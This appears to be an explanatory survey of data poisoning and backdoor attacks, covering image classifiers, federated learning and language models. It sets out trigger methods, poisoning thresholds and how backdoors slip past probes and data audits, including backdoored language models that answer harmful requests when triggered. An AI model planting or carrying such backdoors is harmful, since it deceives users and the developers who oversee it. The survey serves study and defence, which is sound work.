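In the worked example, the loss is nearly flat for the trigger weight $v$ because only the penalty resists a change. The formula predicts that one corrupted example changes $v$ by −0.2, close to the exact value of −0.18, and changes $w$ by only about −0.0002 when $n$ is 10,000. But for 20 corrupted examples, it predicts a change in $v$ of −4, when the exact value is −1.33. It also puts the threshold at about five examples instead of ten. The approximation works only for small changes to a model, which limits its use when the attacker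 wants a large one.

To attack a model, Koh and Liang calculated how small changes to a training image would affect the loss on a target image. They changed the training image in the direction calculated to increase that loss the most, retrained the model and repeated the process. They used Inception v3, a pretrained image network, and trained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. Because the other layers stayed fixed, this amounted to fitting a linear model to fixed features.

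The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Koh and Liang targeted each of the 591 separately. Altering one training image flipped the model's answer for 57% of them, altering two flipped it for 77%, and altering ten flipped it for all but one. People could not see the changes, but in the network's last layer of features, the altered images had moved about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its class. Koh and Liang noted that their method is mathematically equivalent to the 2012 attack on support vector machines, which had needed visible changes. They expected their attack to get harder with more training data.

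### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided simulating the victim's training. Their attacker picks a target image $x^*$, such as a fish, and a base image $b$ from another class, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for a poison image $p$ that resembles the dog to a person but the fish to the network:

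$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^*)\|^2 + \beta \|x - b\|^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of feature values that the network computes just before its final layer. The first term brings the poison close to the target in those features, and the second, weighted by $\beta$, keeps it close to the base in its pixels. The poison therefore still looks like a dog, and a person labeling it would correctly call it one. When the victim trains the final layer, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side, and the target fish, whose features are close to the poison's, usually ends up there too.

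Shafahi and colleagues used the same network and the same kind of dog and fish data as Koh and Liang, and again trained only the last layer. Their attack worked for all 1,099 targets, with one poison image each. On average, accuracy on other images fell by 0.2 percentage points and the boundary rotated by 23 degrees. The researchers cautioned that such a perfect result is not typical. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it had the memorization capacity to fit any labels, including the poison's.

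The attacker must also know how the victim's network computes its features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model, but two images with similar features in one network may have very different features in another.

Letting the other layers train causes a similar problem. Shafahi and colleagues retrained all layers of a smaller network on data with a single poison, an image of a frog whose features matched those of an aeroplane. The early layers changed so that the poison's features resembled a frog's again, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were and the decision boundary barely moved. To prevent this separation, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and used many different base images. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the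 time when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. The boundary again barely moved, but the target's features crossed it along with those of the poisons.

### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues chose the poison by its effect on all the network's parameters. The easiest way to make a network call an otter a labrador would be to insert the otter image into the training set with the label "labrador". An attacker who can't do that can still look for labrador images whose gradients push the parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled otter would. The attacker alters correctly labelled labradors to minimise

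$$1 - \cos\Big(\nabla \ell_{\text{target}}(\theta),\; \sum_{j} \nabla \ell(\tilde z_j, \theta)\Big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is the loss on the otter with the attacker's label. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker needs only one clean, already trained network to calculate this, and no retraining.

When the victim trains on the poisoned data, reducing the ordinary loss can also reduce the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues proved that every update reduces the attacker's loss if its step is small enough and the overall training gradient stays aligned with the gradient of that loss. The attack doesn't guarantee this alignment, because the attacker optimises it for a single set of parameters and the victim's training passes through many others. In the poisoned network the researchers tracked,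 the average alignment stayed positive throughout training, while in the clean network it became negative, as one would expect when a network is learning not to classify the otter as a labrador.

With 1% of the training images altered in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, gradient alignment succeeded 90% of the time against an 18-layer network trained from scratch. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and the feature-collision objective 1.25%. On ImageNet, changing 0.05% of the images fooled a network of the same type 80% of the time, and preparing a poisoned dataset took less than four hours on a graphics processor.

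The attack still depended on details of the victim's training. Victims often crop, shift and flip images at random during training. In one CIFAR-10 test, this reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate recovered to about 91% when the attacker applied the same kinds of changes while preparing the poison. In another benchmark, poison made with one type of network worked 45% of the time on that type but only 8% of the time on a very different one. Preparing the poison with several types of network narrowed this gap.

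### Where the linear picture stops

In the worked example, the trigger is a ready-made feature and training sets only its weight. A deep network also learns the features themselves. Attacks on networks with fixed lower layers come close to fitting this linear explanation, but the poisoned frog example shows how the explanation can fail when every layer is trained. Learned features can also help an attacker, because the network may learn to detect the trigger.

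*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simple case of this exactly. The model is a single neuron that adds a squared term to the linear model. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and gives those examples the wrong label. Clean data varies along every direction, including the trigger's, so the share of corrupted data matters. Without the squared term, success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, much as it depends on $ma^2$ in the worked example. An attacker who corrupts a hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong.

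With the squared term, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$, because the neuron's response to the trigger grows with $\alpha^2$ and the weight training gives that response grows with $\pi\alpha^2$. The same hundredfold reduction in $\pi$ therefore requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In a test based on images of handwritten digits, with $\pi$ at 1% and $\alpha$ at 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the squared term and 15% without it. Estimates from linear models can therefore understate how vulnerable a network is.

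To keep the mathematics exact, Seddik and Seddik assumed that the neuron's feature points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When they let gradient descent find the direction instead, the result reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger. They present the theory as a possible mechanism for the finding by Souly and colleagues that a near-constant number of documents can plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes. The theory explains only part of that finding, because for a trigger of fixed strength, $\pi\alpha^4$ still implies that a fixed share of the dataset must be corrupted, so the required number of corrupted examples would grow with the dataset.

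Experiments on full networks fit some of the linear predictions. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes adding a small pattern to between one and 5,000 images with the same label, in a training set of 60,000, and concludes that networks learn such rare associations. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, covers 161 fine-tuning runs on a language model with four billion parameters. The number of corrupted examples determined whether the model acquired the backdoor, while their share of the data had no consistent relation to the outcome. No run with fewer than 750 corrupted examples implanted the backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data.

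Clean data also kept the backdoor conditional on the trigger in those runs. When corrupted examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden. The two-feature model also predicts this effect. In the worked example, $w$ stays positive however many corrupted examples the attacker adds, provided that $n$ is at least $\lambda$. With fewer clean examples, enough poison can make $w$ negative too, and the model then gives wrong answers without the trigger.

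Unlike the linear model, a deep network can reach different solutions from the same training set. Near the threshold in *SilentCall*, the random seed, which sets the chance elements of a run, determined whether the model learned the backdoor, and the training loss did not indicate whether it had. A deep network also has no single quantity like $\lambda$ from which to calculate the threshold in advance, so researchers have to find it by training models on different amounts of poison.

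## When does data poisoning create a backdoor?

Data poisoning creates a backdoor when the corrupted examples share a feature, called the trigger, that ordinary examples lack, and the model learns to give the attacker's output only when the trigger is present. In the two-feature model, the trigger was a single number. In 2017, two groups of researchers showed that deep networks learn similar backdoors from poisoned images.

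### BadNets

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a neural network. The user specifies the network's structure and accepts the result if it does well enough on test data that the trainer has not seen. Because the structure is fixed, a dishonest trainer can't add a separate component to detect the trigger, and has to train the network's own weights to detect it.

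Their first experiments used small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they checked was always dark in ordinary images. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger and changed the labels, then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. In one set of attacks, they labelled triggered copies of one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5, and tried all 90 pairs. In a more demanding attack, they gave every triggered digit the label of the next digit up, so the network still had to recognise a 3 to call it a 4.

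A clean network misclassified 0.50% of ordinary test images, and the network with the more demanding backdoor misclassified 0.48%. The backdoored network failed to give the attacker's label to 0.56% of triggered images. In the 90 simpler attacks, the error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. The first layer of the backdoored network contained filters (small pattern detectors) that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger.

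These attackers had more power than someone who can only supply data. They could corrupt as much of the training set as they liked, and in some runs they changed the batch size or step size to get training to work.

Gu and colleagues then attacked a system that finds and classifies US traffic signs, using 8,612 images. The trigger was a picture the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and they relabeled stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs.

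| Trigger | All ordinary signs correct | Ordinary speed-limit signs correct | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages in the second column would probably satisfy a user. The third column is less reassuring, because the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points on ordinary speed-limit signs, the class whose label the attacker had put on the poisoned images. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

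In the traffic-sign networks, the researchers found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last convolutional layer, where the network combines simple patterns into larger shapes. The first layer had no filters specific to the trigger. To test the neurons' role, the researchers multiplied the weights feeding them by 20 and then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. The network then classified 45.1% of triggered Swedish signs correctly, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%. These neurons therefore seem to have caused much of the trigger's effect.

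### Blended triggers

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition system whose dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Without poisoning, the system identified 97.83% of test images correctly.

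To hide the trigger from people who look through the training data, they blended it into each face as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $x$ is the face, $k$ is a pattern and $\alpha$ sets how visible the pattern is. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training images and a stronger one later. With a pattern of random noise at $\alpha = 0.2$, which the researchers found hard to notice, 115 poisoned images produced these results:

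| Strength of the pattern at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 53.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary faces was 97.82%, almost the same as before. The rise in attack success fits the linear explanation, in which a trigger's effect is its weight times its strength.

A pair of glasses can also be the trigger. Editing medium-sized purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces made the attack succeed around 90% of the time. Faint sunglasses in the training images worked about as well when the test images showed them at full strength. With the same number of faint examples of large black-framed reading glasses, the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they change more of the face.

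Edited images were not enough to create a backdoor that real glasses would trigger, so the researchers had to add photographs of people wearing the glasses. They tested the attack on five people, leaving each person out of the poisoned photographs used in their own test. For two of them, the attack succeeded on every photograph in the real sunglasses with 40 poisoned images. For the other three, it still failed on some photographs with 200.

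### Why correct labels require more poison

In both attacks, most of the poisoned examples have visibly wrong labels. A person who sees a lorry labelled "bird" may remove it, even without noticing the trigger. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) first tried adding the trigger only to correctly labelled images from the attacker's chosen class. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images of a class, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, 75 images were enough for a very effective attack.

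The two-feature model gives the same result. Suppose the attacker adds examples with $x = 1$, $t = 1$ and the correct label 1. The task weight $w$ already produces nearly the right answer, which leaves almost no error for the trigger weight $v$ to correct. With 10,000 clean examples and $\lambda = 10$, $v$ stays below 0.001 however many such examples the attacker adds. For the model to label a triggered input with $x = -1$ as 1, $v$ would have to exceed $w$, which is about 1.

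Turner and colleagues solved this by altering the poisoned images so that a network finds them hard to classify while a person still sees the correct class. In the two-feature model, this means replacing $x = 1$ with some smaller value $s$ and keeping the label 1. If there are many clean examples, the trigger weight is then

$$v \approx \frac{m(1-s)}{m+\lambda}$$

This exceeds 1 only if $s$ is negative and $m$ is greater than $\lambda/|s|$. The attacker needs more than 10 examples if $s = -1$, as with false labels, and more than 40 if $s = -0.25$. If $s$ is zero or positive, no number of examples is enough. The attacker therefore has to make each image look like another class to the network, but people would see a large change, and a smaller one requires more examples.

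Turner and colleagues tried two methods. One used an image-generating network to move each picture slightly towards another class, which made it blurry. The other, which worked better, altered the pixels to increase the loss of an independently trained classifier. The researchers suggest that a blurry image has few clear features, so the network learns to use the trigger only when few other features are available. This corresponds to $s$ near zero. With the second method, the altered pixels contain features of a wrong class, and the network has to learn that the trigger overrides them.

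With this second method, 75 correctly labelled images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. The complete attack also used a fainter trigger and had to work when the victim randomly cropped and flipped the training images. A trigger in one corner stopped working under those conditions, so the researchers repeated it in all four corners. They then needed at least 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set.

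*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same pattern across later research, with clean-label attacks requiring higher poisoning rates and succeeding less often. Clean-label attacks are harder to detect, however. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), checks for mismatches between images and their labels can expose ordinary backdoor poison but are much less effective against poison whose labels are plausible.

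### What makes the behaviour conditional

To fit both the ordinary and the corrupted examples, a model has to use the trigger to decide which answer to give. If it always gave the attacker's answer, it would have a high loss on the ordinary examples, and if it never did, it would have a high loss on the corrupted ones. The attacker usually doesn't have to supply the ordinary examples, because the victim's own data contains plenty.

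In one test, Turner and colleagues removed this contrast by poisoning all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied so heavily on the trigger that it misclassified every image of that class without it. At lower poisoning rates, the attack had no apparent effect on ordinary accuracy, which was 92% with random cropping and flipping and 87% without.

The clean examples must cover the behaviour that the attacker wants to hide. If the poisoned examples teach a language model to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, thousands of clean cooking questions do little to teach it to refuse those requests when the trigger is absent. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore included the same harmful requests twice in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models. The requests appeared once with the trigger and a harmful answer, and once with no trigger and a refusal.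 For one trigger, the poisoned requests mentioned the year 2027 and the clean ones 2026. A model that reacted to any mention of a year would get the clean examples wrong, so it had to learn to distinguish the two years.

### Three measurements

Let $y$ be the correct answer for an input $x$, $y^*$ the answer the attacker wants, and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger. The attack success rate of a model $f$ is then

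$$\Pr[f(T(x)) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*]$$

The condition excludes inputs for which the attacker's answer is already correct, because counting them could make a clean model appear to have a partly successful backdoor. Clean accuracy is $\Pr[f(x) = y]$.

A model can do well on both measures even if its backdoor has a much broader trigger than the attacker intended. For example, a face-recognition system that reacts to all glasses would also react to the attacker's pair. A third measure, accuracy on near-miss triggers, tests for this. It is $\Pr[f(T'(x)) = y]$, where $T'$ adds something similar but not identical to the trigger. Chen and colleagues measured the corresponding failure rate, which is how often inputs with a wrong trigger still produced the attacker's answer. It was 0% in all of their attacks, including those in which the wrong trigger was another pair of glasses. They tried only a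 few wrong triggers, so this does not show exactly which ones would activate the backdoor.

Ordinary testing measures only clean accuracy. If the bottom right pixel is dark in every test image, a backdoor that responds to a bright pixel there has no effect on the score, and collecting more test images of the same kind won't reveal it. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the digit network with the more demanding backdoor even scored slightly better than the clean network. To measure the attack success rate, a tester would need to know the trigger or find it by searching.

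### Inside a backdoored language model

Near-miss tests can also show what a model has learned to recognise. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. During pretraining, the model's developers planted a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to French in response to three Latin words. The words consist of nine tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

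The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with the words in their original order, about 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 69.8% of the time with the order reversed. When the researchers scrambled the nine tokens across the words, the model preferred French in only 12% of cases. The model had therefore learned a looser trigger than its developers planted, one that depends on the order of the tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words.

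To find out how the trigger works, the researchers used activation patching. They first ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its internal values. They then replaced the trigger with noise and ran the model again, and the output returned to English. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the saved values in one part of the model. The further this moved the output back towards French, the more that part contributed to the trigger's effect.

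In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 layers, many attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, combine the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. The feed-forward part of the final layer, which processes each position separately, then turns most of the signal into a preference for French words, accounting for about 62% of the effect.

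Kulumba and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal values whether it was processing French or English. The probes detected French in every layer when the model processed real French text, but they classified triggered prompts as English between layers 17 and 26. Yet replacing the values at the last position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French. A defender who used these probes to look for French in those layers would have missed the trigger.

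The researchers interpret this to mean that the signal's direction is at right angles to the model's usual representation of French. The evidence for that is weaker, because they found no stable direction for French in those layers to compare it with. Their finding that the whole effect passes through the last position is also partly to be expected, since a language model computes its next token from that position.

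Like the traffic-sign network, Gaperon detects the trigger in one part of the model and produces the attacker's output in another. But the traffic-sign network had groups of neurons dedicated to the trigger, whereas detection in Gaperon is spread over many attention heads. Gaperon's final layer also processes the trigger's signal together with the signal from real French, so removing the backdoor from that layer could damage the model's French. The study analyses only one model and one harmless trigger. A second trigger, for German, gave results too inconsistent to analyse, probably because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

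### Poisoning that leaves no trigger

Ordinary tests reveal availability poisoning because its effect doesn't depend on a trigger. Turner and colleagues note that these attacks mostly work on simple models, because a flexible network can memorise the bad examples without getting worse on clean data. The same flexibility lets a network learn a backdoor while staying accurate on clean data.

A model with targeted poisoning can pass an ordinary test, but the attacker can't extend the attack to other inputs later. If the poison makes a network mistake one photograph of an otter for a labrador, the attacker has no trigger to add to a different otter photograph to get the same result. With a backdoor, the attacker can add the trigger to inputs that nobody had in mind when the model was trained.

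A backdoor is defined by its trigger, not by the kind of harm it causes. In another traffic-sign attack, Gu and colleagues gave random wrong labels to training images that contained the trigger, a yellow square. The resulting network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the square, compared with 82.0% for a clean network. Like availability poisoning, this attack causes general degradation, but it is a backdoor because the degradation occurs only when the trigger is present.

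An experiment by Chen and colleagues is harder to classify. They took a photograph of one person, made five copies, added slight random noise to each and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained system identified the original photograph and new noisy copies of it as the second person. Chen and colleagues call the photograph a key and the attack a backdoor. But the attacker can't add this key to anyone else's photograph, so the attack is closer to targeted poisoning in the terms used here.

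### Topics and people as triggers

In one of the *ToxScreen* attacks, the trigger is a topic. The model becomes negative whenever the user discusses a certain famous person, so ordinary users can set off the behaviour without knowing it. This trigger is easier to find than a nonsense word, because a tester who asks about that person will see the effect. Whether the behaviour counts as hidden depends on which topics the tests cover.

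Another of the benchmark's triggers is semantic. The poisoned examples refer to Joe Biden by phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", while the test prompts use "Joe Biden", which never appears in the training examples. If the attack works, the model has generalised from the phrases it saw to a new one. But it may be responding to the words "Joe" and "Biden", which appear separately in the poisoned examples, rather than to the person. A stricter test would use a description of Biden that shares no words with the training phrases.

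### Triggers absent from the training data

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks in which the poisoned examples don't contain the trigger. One uses feature collision to make ordinary images resemble triggered ones to the network. The trigger, a patch, appears only when the attacker uses the backdoor. In a similar attack on text, the poisoned sentences contain none of the trigger's words. Someone who searches the training data for the trigger won't find it, even if they know what it is.

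In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) removed the attacker's output from the data as well. Their purpose was defensive, to let the owner of a dataset tell whether someone has trained a language model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens. If she put the pair directly into the dataset, the model's developer could stop the model from repeating text it had memorised.

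Instead, the method uses gradient alignment, as *Witches' Brew* did with images, to find other token sequences that teach the model the secret pair. The search is harder with text because a token can't change by a small amount, as a pixel can. The researchers therefore optimised probabilities for the token at each position and then drew the tokens from them.

The researchers tested the method by pretraining models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model with 360 million parameters had to learn four secret prompts of 256 tokens, each with a one-token response, from poison that made up 0.003% of its training tokens. The researchers then checked whether each response was among the model's most likely next tokens. A model that had never trained on the poison would have about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of ranking all four responses in its top 20 predictions, and the actual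 result would be about as unlikely for such a model. This is strong evidence that the model learned from the poison, but it is a weaker result than ranking the secret response first every time.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. In the examples the researchers checked, a poisoned model gave the secret response only to the secret prompt, not to ordinary text, random characters or other random tokens. Scattering pairs of tokens from the secret prompt and response through the data worked much less well, so the method doesn't just teach the model that certain tokens occur together. Putting the secret prompt and response directly into the data still worked best. The poison was gibberish, and an automatic quality filter classified all of it as low quality.

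### Does "backdoor" still name one thing?

In Gu and colleagues' first attack, the bright pixel appeared in the corrupted examples, the attacker added it to later inputs, and the network responded to it. Later attacks need not meet all three conditions. When the trigger is a famous person, ordinary users supply it, not the attacker. In *Winter Soldier*, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the response. Bouaziz and colleagues' wording leaves it unclear whether this counts as a backdoor, since they use "backdooring" in their subtitle but contrast the method with backdoor poisoning in one of their diagrams.

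A backdoor may respond to more than one fixed trigger. *Lilith* (2026) notes that researchers usually test a backdoor with the same trigger they used in training, and examines whether it also responds to triggers the model has never seen. Its method trains a model to place triggered inputs close together in its internal representation, on the attacker's side of the boundary between two answers. A new trigger can then work if it puts an input on that side too, so the attacker can't list every effective trigger in advance.

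"Backdoor" still means that a model acts normally except under a condition that somebody deliberately taught it. *Winter Soldier* and the famous-person attack both fit this definition, although the second is hidden only from tests that don't mention the person. But defenders can no longer infer from the word what to look for in the training data. A search for wrong labels and a repeated pattern could expose the poison in *BadNets*, but would find neither the secret prompt nor the secret response in *Winter Soldier*.

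## How does altering a model directly differ from corrupting its data?

When an attacker alters a model directly, a developer who checked every example in the original training data might find nothing wrong. The attacker needs a way to change the model itself, such as having a copy of it, writing code that its developer reuses, or taking part in its training.

### Retraining a finished model

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who downloads a published network, adds a backdoor and republishes it. The attacker has the whole network but none of its training data. Liu and colleagues report that retraining the network to respond to an arbitrary logo as the trigger hardly works. The logo affects most neurons only slightly, so the retraining has to enlarge many weights, which damages the network's normal behaviour.

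Their method, TrojanNN, fits the trigger to the network. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape and position, finds an internal neuron that pixels in that area can easily influence, and adjusts the pixels to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. In one illustration, the neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10. Increasing the activation this way resembles raising the trigger's strength $a$ in the two-feature model, where a stronger trigger needed fewer examples.

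The attacker also needs examples that preserve the network's normal behaviour. For a face-recognition network, the attacker starts with an average of many unrelated faces and adjusts it until the network confidently identifies it as a particular person. The result usually looks nothing like that person, but it can replace a real photograph in training. After doing this for everyone the network can recognise, the attacker retrains its later layers on two copies of each image, one without the trigger and labelled with the correct name, and one with the trigger and labelled with the name the attacker has chosen.

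Liu and colleagues attacked five networks, including ones for speech recognition and driving. On average, the backdoor added 2.35% to the error on ordinary test data and worked on 96.58% of inputs containing the trigger. The attack took minutes to hours, whereas training such networks from scratch usually takes weeks or months. The attack uses corrupted examples, but the attacker invents them and never adds them to the original developer's data.

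### Editing weights

Knowledge editing changes a particular association in a language model, such as the capital of a country, by calculating a change to some of its weights. *BadEdit* (2024) uses this technique to create a backdoor by linking a trigger to the output the attacker wants. It needs only a few examples and little computation, and it reportedly outperforms earlier ways of poisoning a language model's weights. Like TrojanNN, it requires a copy of the model and a way to get the victim to use the altered version, and it leaves no evidence in the original training data.

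### Changing the architecture

A network's architecture is the set of operations it performs and the connections between them. Developers often copy it from public code and train their own weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in this code. They added a connection that passes the input image through a trigger detector, built from common operations, and then straight to a late layer.

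The trigger is a small checkerboard. The detector measures the amounts of white and black in each three-by-three block of pixels and multiplies them, so a plain white patch doesn't set it off. On ordinary images its output is close to zero and the network works normally. When the checkerboard is present, the detector adds a large number to the late layer's values, which disrupts the network's answer. The detector must rarely respond to ordinary images, or training can adjust the weights to cancel its effect.

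The researchers compared this attack on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and with a "handcrafted" backdoor, which an attacker makes by changing the weights of a trained network directly. They trained 50 networks for each attack. From those with at least 75% accuracy on ordinary images (random guessing would give 10%), they kept the one on which the attack worked best, as an attacker could.

| Attack | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy with trigger |
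|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets (data) | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted (weights) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

The researchers then discarded all the weights and trained the same architectures from scratch on a face dataset. The data and weight backdoors disappeared, but the architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to chance. This can happen without any poison in either the original or the new training data.

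The attacker gives up some control in exchange, because they don't know what weights the victim's training will produce. They can make the network give wrong answers but can't count on a particular one, unless the added components treat the classes differently. The direct connection from input to output is also visible to anyone who examines the architecture closely. However, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, found no mainstream benchmark that labels malicious structures in detail, so defenders have few ways to practise finding them.

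### Malicious updates in federated learning

Suppose 100 equally weighted clients take part in a round of federated learning. The server sends them the shared model's current parameters $\theta$, client $i$ returns an update $u_i$, and the server adds the average:

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} u_i$$

A malicious client has privately trained a backdoored version of the model with parameters $\theta^*$. If it sends the difference $\theta^* - \theta$, the averaging reduces its effect to a hundredth. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, proposed scaling the update up to cancel the averaging, which they called model replacement. If client 1 sends $u_1 = 100(\theta^* - \theta)$, the new model is

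$$\theta' = \theta^* + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=2}^{100} u_i$$

When the other clients barely move the model, the last term is close to zero and the server ends up with the attacker's model. This happens late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out. If a parameter is 2 and the attacker wants it to be 2.3, an unscaled update of 0.3 moves it only to 2.003, while a scaled update of 30 moves it to 2.3.

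In general, the scaling factor is the total number of clients divided by the server's step size. It was about 100 in both of the paper's experiments. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can increase the scale from round to round until the backdoor works.

In one experiment, backdoors made a model trained on CIFAR-10 classify certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. In the other, a model trained on Reddit posts learned to complete a particular sentence with a word the attacker chose. In both, one malicious client raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in one round, without affecting ordinary accuracy. A client that only corrupted its data and sent an unscaled update failed to plant the backdoor in a single round.

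Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let attackers take part repeatedly over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1% of clients gave the same result as corrupting the data of 20%. In word prediction, model replacement averaged a 50% success rate with 0.01% of clients, or 8 out of about 80,000. For a similar result, data poisoning needed 400 clients (0.5%) according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5% of clients according to its results section.

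Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors in federated learning fade once the attacker stops taking part, because honest clients keep updating the model. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests of attacks made in a single round, even a weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted later in training tended to last much longer than those planted early, which disappeared quickly.

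Auditing the data is difficult here because it stays on the clients' devices. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined update to the server. Even if an auditor asked for the data, a client could hand over clean examples, unless it also had to prove that it had computed its update from them.

### Limiting the size of updates

Model replacement requires an unusually large update, so an obvious defence is to shrink any update whose length exceeds a limit $S$:

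$$u_i \leftarrow u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\|u_i\|}\right)$$

With 100 clients and a limit of $S$ on the size of each update, each client can move the model by at most $S/100$ per round. In the single-parameter example, a limit of 1 would reduce the attacker's update from 30 to 1, and the parameter would move to 2.01 instead of 2.3.

Several malicious clients can still combine their smaller updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a version of the defence that also adds random noise, with 1,000 clients per round. Some word-prediction backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 5% of those clients. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average lowered word-prediction accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even with no attacker present.

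### Can corrupted data do the same?

Direct access is at least as powerful as data access in this setting, since a client that can send any update can train on corrupted data and send the result, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) points out. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved a version of the less obvious reverse claim, that data access is at least as powerful as direct access. "Byzantine" describes a participant that may send anything.

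Their proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client has its own model $\theta_i$ and a shared model $\rho$ connects them. One common version minimises

$$\sum_i L_i(\theta_i) + \lambda \sum_i \|\rho - \theta_i\|^2$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on client $i$'s data. For any given local models, the best $\rho$ is their average.

Suppose each model is the slope $\theta$ in $y = \theta x$, and 99 honest clients have enough data with a slope of 2 to keep their local slopes at 2. To bring the shared slope to 2.3, the last client needs a local slope of 32, because $(99 \times 2 + 32)/100 = 2.3$. A client that can send anything can scale its update to report this slope. A client that can only choose its data can achieve the same result by inventing enough examples with $y = 32x$ and then training honestly.

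The theorem applies this idea to any target for the shared model. It assumes that every client's loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and that the server's step size is constant. It also assumes that a client with enough consistent data ends up with a local model close to the one that generated the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this condition. Under these assumptions, if a client can steer the shared model to a target by sending arbitrary updates that converge, some fixed dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes, and the converse also holds.

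They tested the idea on handwritten digits, with ten honest clients that had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the shared model to label every digit as the next one up, and succeeded with 2,000 invented images. Some pixel values in those images were outside the normal range, and a version of the attack that kept them within it needed much more data.

The theorem mostly doesn't cover deep networks, because exchanging two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the behaviour, so data can't determine a unique set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that the theory still applies when only the last layer is trained, if the attacker can create inputs with the required features. The theorem also puts no limit on the amount of corrupted data.

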